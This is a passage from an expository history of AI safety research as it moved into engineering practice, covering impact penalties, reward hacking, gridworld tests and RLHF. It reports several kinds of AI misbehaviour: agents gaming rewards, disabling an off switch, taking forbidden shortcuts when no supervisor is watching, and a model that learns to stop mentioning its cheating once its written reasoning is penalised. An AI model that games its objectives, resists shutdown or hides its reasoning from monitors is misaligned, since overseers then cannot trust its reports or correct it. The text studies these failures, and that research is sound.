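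The movement had already discussed one of the paper's remedies, a penalty on impact. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, a LessWrong post that the paper cites, Armstrong (2012) imagined a superintelligent program with the goal of making a thousand paperclips, and looked for a way to stop it from transforming the universe to do so. Armstrong proposed penalising the difference between the expected future with the AI and the expected future without it. The program could estimate this difference from a huge list of measurements, such as every country's GDP and the volume of sewage pumped through every city. A commenter objected that the AI might deploy massive amounts of nanotechnology to cancel out its own accidental effects. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, developed the idea for powerful systems with simple or even dangerous goals.

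Amodei and colleagues kept the penalty for side effects but illustrated it with a robot knocking over a vase instead of a paperclip factory. They also connected the penalty to methods that machine learning researchers knew, including transfer learning, which reuses what a system learned on one task for another, and reachability analysis, which checks whether a system can always return to a safe state.

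Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, later worked on the problem at DeepMind. In slightly simplified notation, their robot's reward at each step is

r − β · d(s, s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the current state of the world, and s′ is a baseline state. The function d measures how far apart the two states are, and β sets the penalty per unit of difference. A robot will still break eggs to make an omelette if the reward for the omelette is larger than the total penalty.

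Let d be the number of objects that nobody can restore to their baseline condition. Suppose delivering the box earns 10 points, walking round the vase loses 1 point for the extra time, and β is 3. Walking through the vase breaks it, so d is 1 and the score is 10 − 3 = 7. Walking round it scores 10 − 1 = 9, so the robot goes round.

The simplest baseline is the state of the room when the robot started work. Amodei and colleagues called this very naive, because the penalty then covers changes that the robot did not cause. Suppose someone in the room is about to eat a sandwich. Nobody can restore an eaten sandwich, so the robot's score falls from 9 to 6 once it is eaten. If the robot can take the sandwich away first and loses only 1 point for doing so, it ends up with 8. The designer wanted the robot to leave the room alone, but the penalty gives it a reason to take the sandwich.

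Krakovna and colleagues produced this behaviour in a small simulated restaurant. A dish of sushi moved along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer, and the agent could reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it touched the dish. When the penalty used the starting state as its baseline, the agent moved the dish off the belt.

A better baseline is the state the room would be in now if the robot had stood still. The person would have eaten the sandwich anyway, so the robot no longer loses points for the meal. Leaving the person alone scores 9 and taking the sandwich scores 8.

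This comparison with a passive policy also has problems, and Amodei and colleagues pointed out two. Standing still is not always passive, because a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it. They suggested using a known safe but inefficient way of doing the task as the baseline instead. It is also unclear how to define d, because a spinning fan never changes in one description of a room but changes all the time in another.

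Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated a stranger failure, which they called offsetting. Their agent earned a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it reached the end and broke. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counted as a deviation from the baseline. The agent therefore collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

They fixed this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step, and by projecting the effects of both choices forward to detect delayed damage. They also needed a measure that distinguishes one broken vase from a hundred. With these changes, the agent avoided all three kinds of bad behaviour they tested, though they called this "a bare minimum" for an agent that is safe and useful.

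Penalising influence is no easier than penalising change. Amodei and colleagues wanted a robot to avoid carrying a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it did not plan to use the water there. They considered an existing measure of influence called empowerment, the most information an agent's actions could carry into the future state of the world. But a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can either press it or not.

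Another difficulty is that some tasks are meant to have large effects. Taylor and colleagues considered a system that has to build a house with low impact in their MIRI agenda, published the same year. The owner's life and the local economy will change once the owner moves in, so the system might score better by building the house and keeping the owner out. A designer can rule this out only by telling the system which effects people want. Krakovna said in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that a useful impact measure probably cannot be independent of human values.

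The penalty on side effects had seemed like a way to avoid specifying human values in full, but work on it led researchers back to that problem. Replacing the example of a paperclip factory with a room containing a vase let them run experiments and find out where their proposals failed, though it did not make the problem easier.

### Reward hacking

The movement had long worried about wireheading, in which a system takes control of the mechanism that delivers its reward. Amodei and colleagues presented it as a special case of reward hacking and listed it alongside causes familiar to software engineers.

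One cause is that the robot sees only part of its surroundings, so a robot rewarded for seeing no mess can earn the reward by closing its eyes. Another is Goodhart's law, the rule from economics that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. Cleaning well takes a lot of bleach, but a robot rewarded for using bleach may pour it down the drain. Feedback loops are a third cause. If an advertising system shows popular ads in larger type, more people click on them, and a brief burst of clicks can keep one ad on top permanently. The paper drew on earlier research into such loops in ad placement, as well as work on adversarial examples and the circuit that turned itself into a radio.

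Amodei and colleagues attributed these cases to a few general causes that make the right objective hard for anyone to write, not only for careless designers. They argued that those causes are a proper subject for research.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" covers wireheading in a single list entry, which contains the paper's most alarming sentence. When a person supplies the reward, the agent may have an "incentive to coerce or harm them in order to get reward". OpenAI's announcement of the paper used the word "wireheading", while Google's did not.

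*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests ten partial remedies. For example, designers could cap the reward, or combine several rewards that are hard to game all at once. They could also set trip wires, weaknesses they deliberately leave in the system and monitor so that they can stop an agent that exploits one. The paper warns that a sufficiently capable agent might recognize a trip wire and do less obvious harm instead. MIRI's staff had given much the same warning in 2010 about unsafe systems that imitate safe ones.

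### Scalable oversight

The best way to judge whether a robot has cleaned an office is to have someone inspect it for a few hours, but nobody can do that for every attempt the robot makes in training. Designers instead use signs that are easier to check, such as visible dirt, and the robot may learn to score well on those signs while leaving a mess that an inspector would find. In *Transcript* (Conn, 2016), an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Amodei described a robot that asks about every object before throwing it away. It would always do the right thing, but "no one would sell any robots to do that".

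One section of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" drew partly on an informal blog essay about "AI control" by one of the paper's authors. The paper turned the essay's idea into a machine learning task called semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward in only a small share of episodes but researchers evaluate it on all of them. As a first experiment, the paper suggested giving the reward in a random 10% of episodes of a simple exercise, such as balancing a pole, and checking whether the agent learned nearly as quickly as usual. The task was connected to existing work on active learning, where a system chooses which examples a person should label. Companies later took a related approach when they trained models on people's comparisons of outputs.

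Taylor and colleagues at MIRI distinguished a related problem, "informed oversight", from the one Amodei and colleagues described. Amodei and colleagues were concerned with feedback that is hard to obtain, while MIRI was concerned with complex systems that might deceive the people giving feedback, even when it is easy to obtain. For instance, a program rewarded for writing good novels might plagiarise one, because copying a book is easier than detecting the copying. As these concerns moved into machine learning practice, the difficulty of obtaining feedback became the main problem and deception mostly dropped out.

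### Safe exploration and distributional shift

Safe exploration was the problem in the paper that owed least to the alignment movement. A learning system has to try actions whose results it cannot predict, so a robot helicopter that experiments with its propellers may crash. Amodei and colleagues called safe exploration arguably the most studied of their problems and mainly summarised existing methods, such as practising in a simulator or learning from an expert's demonstrations. Engineers could also program a helicopter to climb whenever it got too close to the ground. This approach works if they can list every danger in advance, but Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could do so for a system running a power grid.

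Distributional shift had a large literature too. Suppose a speech recogniser is trained on data with distribution p₀ and then used on data with distribution p*. One standard correction assumes that only the mix of inputs x has changed, not the right answer y for a given input. It weights each training example by p*(x)/p₀(x). If noisy recordings make up 10% of the training data and 50% of the recordings in use, each noisy recording counts 0.5/0.1 = 5 times and each clean one counts 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56 times.

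If the training data contains no noisy recordings, there is nothing to reweight. The designers also cannot test the assumption, because they have few or no correct answers for the new data. The system may therefore fail without anyone noticing, which Amodei and colleagues considered especially dangerous. They wanted systems that usually perform well on unfamiliar data and can detect when they are performing badly.

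MIRI had listed a very similar problem in 2014 as "inductive ambiguity identification", and Taylor and colleagues agreed that "the underlying technical challenge is the same". Most engineers would have found the older name baffling, but they had all seen a model fail on new data, and they could want such failures fixed without having a view on superintelligence. Amodei mentioned an embarrassing example from Google itself, whose photo software had labelled Black people as gorillas. He attributed this partly to training data that consisted largely of white people.

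### "A middle space"

Amodei had moved to OpenAI by the time the institute interviewed him in August 2016. He said that the safety research he had found within machine learning was scattered, often tied to particular applications, and in many cases older than the recent advances in neural networks. He had also read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking, but he believed that researchers who wanted to know how systems go wrong should, for now, study the kinds of system that people were building. He placed the paper in a "middle space" between the existing machine learning research and the work of Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

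Amodei thought he was still addressing the movement's concerns. He argued that side effects and reward hacking, in a system more powerful than people, could lead to some of the scenarios that Bostrom described. He called his difference with the movement "more tactical". He wanted problems on which a researcher could run a test, learn something and test again.

Amodei said that the paper had been received better than he expected. News stories had presented the authors as serious engineers, and Oren Etzioni, who disputed the danger from superintelligence, had told a reporter that these were the right people asking the right questions. Amodei was describing the reception of his own paper, but Karnofsky's post supports his account, at least for the movement's funders. Karnofsky was "very excited" about the paper and recommended it to anyone who wanted to judge whether research could reduce the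 risk.

MIRI also welcomed the paper but had a stricter standard. Taylor and colleagues wanted solutions that would still work on far more capable systems. They considered a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it depended on the system failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk from the same year, gives the example of a robot with a 99.9% chance of successfully making a sandwich. The robot might raise that chance to 99.9999% by making sure nobody could switch it off. An impact penalty that stops a weak robot from breaking vases provides little evidence about how to stop a more capable one from preventing its own shutdown.

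Amodei and colleagues hoped that work on current systems would carry over, but in 2016 neither side could prove its case. The argument for their approach was that it produced results people could check. DeepMind's researchers discovered offsetting, for example, because they had a definite proposal to test. But *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* barely covered two central parts of the 2014 argument. It mentioned superintelligence mainly as a topic that Amodei and colleagues preferred not to discuss, and it mentioned resistance to shutdown in a parenthesis, as "an interesting problem in its own right".

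The paper also required little of most researchers. In the interview, Amodei said he did not much mind if even a large part of the field left social impact to others, as long as enough people worked on it. David Krueger had encountered a similar tolerance at conferences.

### Blogs, textbooks and lectures

Engineers who did not follow alignment research could now learn about the five problems from ordinary professional sources. *Concrete problems in AI safety*, a November 2017 entry on Adrian Colyer's blog The Morning Paper, summarised the work for programmers. Colyer assured them that "There's no sensationalism here" and called the discussion "very grounded and pragmatic". He turned the research problems into a list of "failure modes", such as "insufficient oversight" and "fragility in the face of distributional shift". Security guidance later reused some of these terms.

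The third edition of Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* covers the five problems in a section called *Social Impact*, which presents them as challenges for anyone who deploys reinforcement learning in the real world and does not mention superintelligence. The textbook replaces the paper's cleaning robot with a delivery robot, which should not run over cats but may be unable to avoid ants. The robot might hack its reward by putting all the mail in the garbage, since that leaves no undelivered mail.

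The slides for *Machine Learning in Production*, a course taught at Carnegie Mellon University in autumn 2022, adapt the material the most. The lecturers present alignment as a requirements problem, meaning that engineers should identify everyone a product affects and work out in advance what could go wrong for them. One slide covers existential risk and cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from unaligned AI within a century. The lecturers then say that alignment is "not a real concern" for the kind of products the course considers.

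On the next slide they list "practical alignment problems", such as whether a model's goal matches the product's and whether the product's goal matches the user's. They were teaching the movement's vocabulary while rejecting its main conclusion. Amodei and colleagues had made this possible by describing the problems without relying on that conclusion.

These three sources show that the five problems had entered professional education, but not that any company tested its products differently as a result.

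### What the five problems leave out

The Carnegie Mellon lecturers also told their students that safety is a property of a whole system, not of a piece of software on its own. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, of the AI Now Institute at New York University, made a similar point against the 2016 paper in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024). They compared three of the original five problems with real incidents.

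They chose two fatal car crashes as examples for safe exploration. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. But Uber was testing the car because it expected the software to make mistakes, and it had hired an operator to step in, who was looking at a phone. Managers could check recordings of the operators but rarely did, and the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

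In the other crash, in Florida in May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck that its system had failed to distinguish from the sky. Alignment researchers had studied how to build machines that people can safely interrupt, and the driver could have overridden this one at any time, but he did not. Investigators found that he had relied on the system too much and had not understood its limits, and that Tesla's method of keeping drivers attentive did not work.

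Raji and Dobbe's example of a side effect is the Netflix Prize, a public contest to improve the company's film recommendations. The contest data exposed subscribers' private records, and some of them sued. Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have been as willing to compromise without the unusually strong protection US law gives video records. They also object that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" covers only the side effects of what a system does, when building one can also harm people, such as the poorly paid workers who label disturbing images.

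"Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited" illustrates scalable oversight with IBM's Watson at the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, where the center spent $62 million on the tool over five years. Privacy law kept Watson from using patient records, so it drew on treatment guidelines and journal articles. When regulators approved a new cancer drug based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer, doctors revised their guidelines for lung cancer, but Watson's recommendations would not change on the basis of four cases. The project closed before any doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on patients.

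Raji and Dobbe conclude that AI safety focuses too much on what a developer controls, such as the reward function and training conditions. They found that official investigators seldom blamed a technical malfunction alone. They want researchers to start from real cases, study mistakes in everyday engineering, and give people affected by a system a say in what counts as safe.

Much of this criticism has a good answer. Amodei and colleagues never offered the five problems as a complete account of harm from AI. They listed privacy, fairness and abuse as separate subjects, and wrote that good methods for limiting side effects would not replace extensive testing. Technical failures also contributed to both crashes, and a car that had recognised the pedestrian or the truck might not have needed an attentive driver. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, including Schulman and Steinhardt, later expanded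 the vocabulary. Their 2021 research agenda, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, included monitoring and the hazards of deployment among its four main problems.

The reply works less well for Netflix. Amodei and colleagues define an accident by comparing what a system does with what its designer intended, and Netflix got the better recommendations it wanted. The harm fell on subscribers, whose interests the designers had ranked lower. The paper's definition does not cover harm that a designer foresees and accepts.

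"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also proposes work only for researchers. It includes nothing for the managers who decide when a product is ready, or for those who, like managers at Uber, can check on their operators but rarely do.

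## Safety teams and research blogs at OpenAI and DeepMind

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had listed five problems, and working on them now required full-time researchers. OpenAI and DeepMind hired some, including several from the alignment movement. The new teams wrote papers as well as blog posts that engineers could read quickly.

### From the institutes to the laboratories

Jan Leike worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute before joining DeepMind. Krakovna of the Future of Life Institute also joined DeepMind. Paul Christiano, who had written papers with MIRI's researchers as a student, joined OpenAI in 2017, and Leike moved there in 2021.

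In March 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, sixty times what it had given MIRI the previous August, and Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Amodei and Christiano worked at OpenAI while advising Open Philanthropy, so the foundation was partly funding its own advisers. It disclosed this, and expected its partnership with OpenAI to matter more than the money.

80,000 Hours, a careers charity within effective altruism, addressed people who were still choosing an employer. In its podcast episode *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), Robert Wiblin told listeners that systems developed from DeepMind's research might one day have more influence over the future of life than humans do. The episode's web page linked to DeepMind's vacancies and described openings for programme managers, recruiters and communications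 staff.

### The boat race

In December 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an experiment that had gone wrong in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild*. The experiment used CoastRunners, a video game in which boats race round a course. Players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for getting round the course. OpenAI assumed that a high score would mean a good race, so it put the game into an internal benchmark for racing.

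The program found a lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It steered its boat in a circle, timing each lap to hit all three as they came back. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but the program scored 20% more on average than human players.

Anyone looking only at the benchmark would have concluded that the program raced boats better than people. An engineer could learn from this to watch what a system does before believing its score.

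Clark and Amodei called the behaviour "harmless and amusing" in a game. Their wider objection, which any engineer would accept, was that systems should be reliable and predictable. They suggested having the program imitate human players or asking people to rate its attempts, and thought that a very small amount of feedback might have stopped the circling. They also suggested training it on many similar games so that it could learn what usually counts as winning. They recognised that this could fail, because a program trained on games with only a small penalty for leaving the road might learn that the penalty is small everywhere.

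The boat became the standard example of reward hacking. Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025) still teaches it. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm and near-harm from AI, classifies it as "post-deployment", although OpenAI had only run an experiment.

### Gridworlds

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind turned the anecdote into a test that anyone could run. They released a set of small environments, none larger than ten squares by ten, in which an agent moves one square at a time. They chose the problems with very powerful future systems in mind. Several came almost directly from the movement. Max Harms and others at MIRI helped develop one, and the philosopher Toby Ord suggested another.

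Each environment has two scoring rules. The agent learns from the reward function, R. The performance function, R*, measures what the designers wanted and is hidden from the agent. Leike and colleagues call a task a robustness problem if the two functions are identical, because the agent has the right goal and only has to cope with difficult conditions. They call it a specification problem if the functions differ.

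The team trained two well-known learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each environment. In the specification problems, both learned to collect a lot of visible reward, mostly by behaving in ways the designers did not intend.

| Environment | Loophole in the visible reward | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|
| Off switch | A button disables an interruption that would cost reward | A2C pressed the button; Rainbow ignored the interruption |
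| Side effects | Pushing a box where nobody can retrieve it costs nothing | Both disregarded whether the box could come back |
| Absent supervisor | A forbidden shortcut costs 30 points, but only under supervision | Both took the shortcut when the supervisor was away |
| Boat race | Stepping back and forth over one arrow pays as well as doing laps | Both dithered on the spot |
| Tomato watering | A bucket over the head makes every plant look watered | Both used the bucket |

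The off-switch environment shows why an agent with no instinct for survival would disable its own off switch. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for every step. On the direct route, it has a 50% chance of an interruption, which holds it in place until the episode ends at step 100. It can avoid this by taking a detour to press a button that disables the switch. Suppose the direct route takes 8 steps and the detour takes 12. Going direct earns 50 − 8 = 42 half the time and −100 the other half, an average of −29, while pressing the button always earns 50 − 12 = 38. The hidden function used to evaluate the agent counts only the episodes without an interruption, so it gives 42 for the direct route and 38 for the detour, and an agent that leaves the button alone scores higher.

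Rainbow left it alone because it estimates how good each move would be if the best moves followed, regardless of what actually follows, so an interruption does not lower its estimate of the route. A2C learns from the actual results of its own behaviour, including interruptions. The result also required a small change to how Rainbow recorded overridden moves.

The same property hurt Rainbow in another environment, where the agent could drink whisky for 5 points on its way to a gold coin worth 50. Drinking made nine in ten of its later moves random. Rainbow drank the whisky because it estimated the value of doing so as though its later moves would be unaffected. A version with a different learning rule, which accounted for the randomness, avoided the whisky. An engineer who chooses between such algorithms for speed or stability is also choosing, probably without knowing it, how the system will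 respond to an off switch.

The agents did badly on some robustness problems too. When the testers moved a bridge over a lava lake by one square, Rainbow averaged −72.5 points and A2C −78.5, and in some runs the agent headed straight into the lava.

The specification problems can be criticized as unfair because the agents had no way of knowing the performance function R*. Leike and colleagues admit that the failures were to be expected, since the algorithms were not designed for such tasks. The results are therefore more an illustration of the problem than a discovery. Leike and colleagues respond to the criticism that designers do leave things out of reward functions, and that they want agents to follow the spirit of an objective rather than its letter.

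The most useful argument Leike and colleagues make is that specification should probably take priority over robustness, because agents have no incentive to fix a badly specified reward. An agent that falls into lava loses reward, so training pushes it to become more robust. An agent with a bucket over its head already gets the maximum reward, so nothing in its reward will correct it. The same reasoning applies to a company, which will hear quickly about a product that crashes but may never hear about one that only appears to work well.

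The absent-supervisor test also retained part of the 2014 argument that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had largely dropped. Leike and colleagues connected the test to Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it no longer has to. Their everyday example was diesel cars that ran differently when they detected an emissions test.

### Specification, robustness and assurance

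In September 2018 DeepMind's safety researchers started a blog. *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018), a post by Krakovna, announced it on LessWrong, the movement's forum. The blog's first post, by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini, divided technical AI safety into specification (defining what the system is for), robustness (keeping it working when conditions change or somebody attacks it), and assurance (monitoring it while it runs and being able to step in).

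Ortega and Maini divide specification further into three types. The ideal specification is what the designers want, the design specification is the blueprint they use to build the system, and the revealed specification is what the system actually does. OpenAI's boat followed its design specification, but that specification didn't capture what the designers wanted. In the lava world, the design specification was fine, but the system's behaviour departed from it. An engineer with a misbehaving model can use this distinction to decide whether to rewrite the objective or collect better training data.

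The scheme also reclassified interruption, the ability to shut an agent down. "AI Safety Gridworlds" (2017) had treated it as a specification problem, a matter of the agent's objective. Ortega and Maini placed it under assurance, among the controls that operators apply from outside. This version was easier to adopt because most companies already have people who monitor running software and can shut it down. But it also made it easier to overlook that a capable agent might have a reason to interfere with a shutdown.

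Analytics India Magazine, a trade publication, explained the three areas. Within weeks the terms had also reached safety engineers outside machine learning. In *AI and safety* (Alexander, 2018), a message to a system safety mailing list, Rob Alexander of the University of York told colleagues that DeepMind had "taken to calling" a familiar gap the distinction between revealed and ideal specifications. He added that the problem was not limited to machine learning or software. DeepMind's terms probably spread more easily because they described a problem engineers already knew.

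CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, later used the same three headings in a brief on AI safety. The brief did not cover how to train operators or how to fit AI into existing systems, though CSET agreed that both deserved attention. Raji and Dobbe had traced the causes of real accidents largely to those areas.

### Sixty loopholes

Krakovna had meanwhile been collecting cases like the boat in a public list. She wrote in a post that she wanted behaviour that was "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". Kotaku, a video game news site, covered the list because so many of the entries involved games, and it quoted her post.

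By April 2020 the list had about 60 entries, and Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues used it in *Specification gaming* (2020) to explain the problem on DeepMind's main blog. In one case, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which put the bottom face on top. A better rule would also require the top face to be above the bottom face and the bottom face to line up with the blue block, but it is easy to miss one of these conditions even in a simple task.

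Krakovna and colleagues observe that a researcher testing learning algorithms can regard the flipped block as a success, because the algorithm found a clever way to earn the reward, but that it is a failure for someone who wants the blocks stacked. They also argue that better algorithms need better specifications, since a weak algorithm may never find a loophole that a strong one exploits. For a working engineer, this means that a reward that caused no trouble for years can start to fail after the algorithm is upgraded, even though nobody has changed the reward.

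The list's 60 cases show how varied the loopholes are, but not how often a given project will encounter one, because the compilers collected striking failures and did not count the systems that behaved as intended.

The post then discusses products, such as a traffic app that could nudge its users towards destinations that are easier to reach. It mentions wireheading, the movement's old worry, in a single sentence near the end.

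### Kohli and the bridge

Pushmeet Kohli joined DeepMind from Microsoft in about 2017 and led a team on safe and robust AI. A separate team worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems able to do almost any intellectual task. Kohli described the two as sister teams that shared techniques, one working on current problems and the other on problems expected in a few years.

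Kohli's own team wanted to do more than test a model on a sample of inputs. One of his adversarial examples was a picture of a school bus that a classifier labels an ostrich. Nobody can check every possible change to a picture one at a time, but Kohli explained that a few equations can enclose them all, much as four walls, a floor and a ceiling enclose every point in a room. The researchers then calculate what the network does to the whole enclosed region. If the resulting range of answers doesn't include "ostrich", they have proved that no change of that kind will produce the error. The method came from software verification and shares its familiar limit, which Kohli stressed: engineers can only verify what they can specify.

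In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kohli rejected the idea that safety is a burden on the real work. He compared it to wearing a seatbelt on a drive around the world. The belt hardly matters on a one-kilometre trip, but over that distance it makes the driver more likely to arrive. Kohli also agreed completely with Wiblin's analogy that nobody employs bridge builders and then a separate group of specialists to stop the bridge falling down.

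This is a good argument for getting ordinary engineers to care. It makes reliability part of everyone's job and gives managers a commercial reason to pay for it. It also fits Kohli's advice to listeners who could not get the safety jobs they wanted. He told them that robustness and machine learning in general "are not different from each other", so they could work on it almost anywhere. By that standard, though, someone who set out to prevent a catastrophe could take any machine learning job and believe they were still working to prevent one.

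The seatbelt and bridge analogies fail where safety conflicts with shipping. A seatbelt does not slow the car, but holding back a model for six months slows the company. A bridge collapse harms the builder as well as the public, whereas the diesel cars in the gridworlds paper sold well because they were designed to cheat on the test. Bridge building also depends on independent inspectors who can close the bridge.

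Wiblin asked Kohli whether it might be better to delay some work on capabilities until safety research had caught up. Kohli called the answer "contextual". He said people should understand a system before using it where lives depend on it, but experiments and proofs of concept could go ahead. That rule is reasonable for deployment, but it does not cover the movement's central case, in which the experiment itself is dangerous.

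Rohin Shah, who summarised the interview in the Alignment Newsletter, liked the comparison with software but thought it missed a difference. Engineers can write down what a traffic light must never do, but nobody can do the same for a very capable general system, whose mistakes could do extreme harm. Kohli's advice also doesn't require a company to slow anything down. A commenter went further than Shah and complained that DeepMind's leaders seemed either not to know or not to accept Bostrom's idea of differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones.

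### Google's report of October 2026

The companies have since written much more frankly about the danger. Shah, by then at Google, was the contact for DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which begins with the risk of incidents serious enough "to significantly harm humanity". Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes a chapter to loss of control, and one of its headings covers "specification gaming, cheating and overreach".

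The announcement that went with that report was *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Anca Dragan had earlier written papers with Stuart Russell on off switches and obedient robots. The announcement describes a mistake similar to the boat and bucket examples. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and engineers read it, or have another model read it, to catch cheating. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this written reasoning as well. The model could then lower its penalty by cheating less or by mentioning its cheating less.

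Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Signs of cheating in the solutions themselves rose by 26%, according to a passage of the full report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). If those signs track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, about 46 of them unmentioned. A reader of the reasoning could then catch only 80, down from 89. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts at about the same rate, which points to the penalty as the cause.

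Kohli's argument explains why Google would look for this, since customers do not want code that cheats to pass their tests. But a manager who tracked only the shortcuts the model discussed in its reasoning would have thought the model was getting safer, and would have had a strong commercial reason to keep the penalty. Dragan and Popa cite the run to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The run was small and contributed to no product, so it is weak evidence of how often Argon itself hides a shortcut.

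## Training on human feedback, from safety research to product

OpenAI's post about the boat race had suggested asking people to rate the program's attempts, since a person can easily see that a boat going in circles is not racing. Six months later, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a practical way to do this. Their method, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model against a reward learned from people's comparisons of its outputs. By 2022 OpenAI was using RLHF on a commercial product, and it has become a more standard part of ordinary engineering than any other piece of alignment research.

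### A backflip from 900 comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) began with tasks such as scrambling an egg. Nobody knows how to turn a robot's sensor readings into a formula for well-scrambled eggs, and a rough formula can lead to reward hacking. The paper connected this difficulty to concerns raised by Bostrom and Russell and in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

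A person could demonstrate the task instead, but not if the robot has many joints and a body unlike a human one. Having a person score everything the robot does is also impractical, because these systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. Christiano and colleagues therefore used a small sample of people's judgements to train a second network, the reward model, to predict how people would judge the agent's behaviour. Its predictions served as the reward for all of the agent's practice.

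The human judges watched pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long. They picked the better clip, called the two equal, or said they could not compare them. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons rather than scores because people gave comparisons more consistently. Most of the judges were contractors, who had read one or two sentences about the task and took three to five seconds over each pair. The judges kept comparing new clips while the agent trained, so the reward model could keep up with the agent's changing behaviour.

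In the best-known result, a simulated robot learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that the researchers made in under an hour. On standard robotics tasks, where the researchers could measure performance with a true score, training on 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on that score.

Results on Atari games were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human feedback beat one trained on the real score, because the judges rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Q\*bert, the feedback-trained agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In all these tests, people judged less than 1% of what the agents did. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 for computing and $36 for five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage.

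They also found a failure like the one in the boat race. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model sometimes learned only part of the goal. In Pong, this produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it kept the ball going back and forth indefinitely.

### From comparisons to a reward

For a language model, people compare pieces of text instead of clips. The reward model reads a prompt and a reply and gives the reply a score, r. The probability that a person will prefer reply A to reply B is then

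σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other.

Engineers fit the reward model by making the choices people actually made as probable as possible. For each comparison, they reduce the loss

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

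Suppose a labeller prefers summary A to summary B, but the reward model gives A a score of 0.2 and B a score of 1.2. The difference is −1, which gives the labeller's choice a probability of only 27% and a loss of 1.31. Training raises A's score and lowers B's. If the scores are eventually reversed, the probability rises to 73% and the loss falls to 0.31. The adjustment is larger when the model is more wrong, because the slope of the loss is 0.73 in the first case and 0.27 in the second. After thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score summaries that nobody has read.

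### What the penalty prevents

The language model now writes replies, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely. But the reward model is reliable only on text similar to what people compared. If the language model moves too far from that text, it may find replies that score well by mistake. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty:

R = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt and y is the reply. The model in training gives that reply the probability π(y|x), and the starting model gave it ρ(y|x). The average of the logarithm, called the KL divergence, measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that movement.

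*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) shows that this training would ideally make each reply's new probability proportional to ρ(y|x) · e^(r/β). Suppose a prompt has three possible replies. The reward model gives a helpful one a score of 1 and a dull one 0. The third is gibberish unlike anything the labellers saw, and the reward model wrongly gives it 3.

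| β | Helpful reply | Dull reply | Gibberish | Average score from the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 52% | 47% | 0.1% | 0.53 |
| 1 | 72% | 27% | 1% | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 11% | 9% | 1.07 |
| 0.25 | 14% | 0.3% | 85% | 2.71 |

With β at 10, training changes almost nothing. Lowering β helps until about 0.5, but at 0.25 the model mostly writes gibberish. The average score in the table keeps rising as β falls, so an engineer who relied on that score alone would choose the worst model.

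Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty and trained a model to write cheerful text, using an automatic score for how positive the text was. The model produced gibberish such as "Love this ride instantly tightly".

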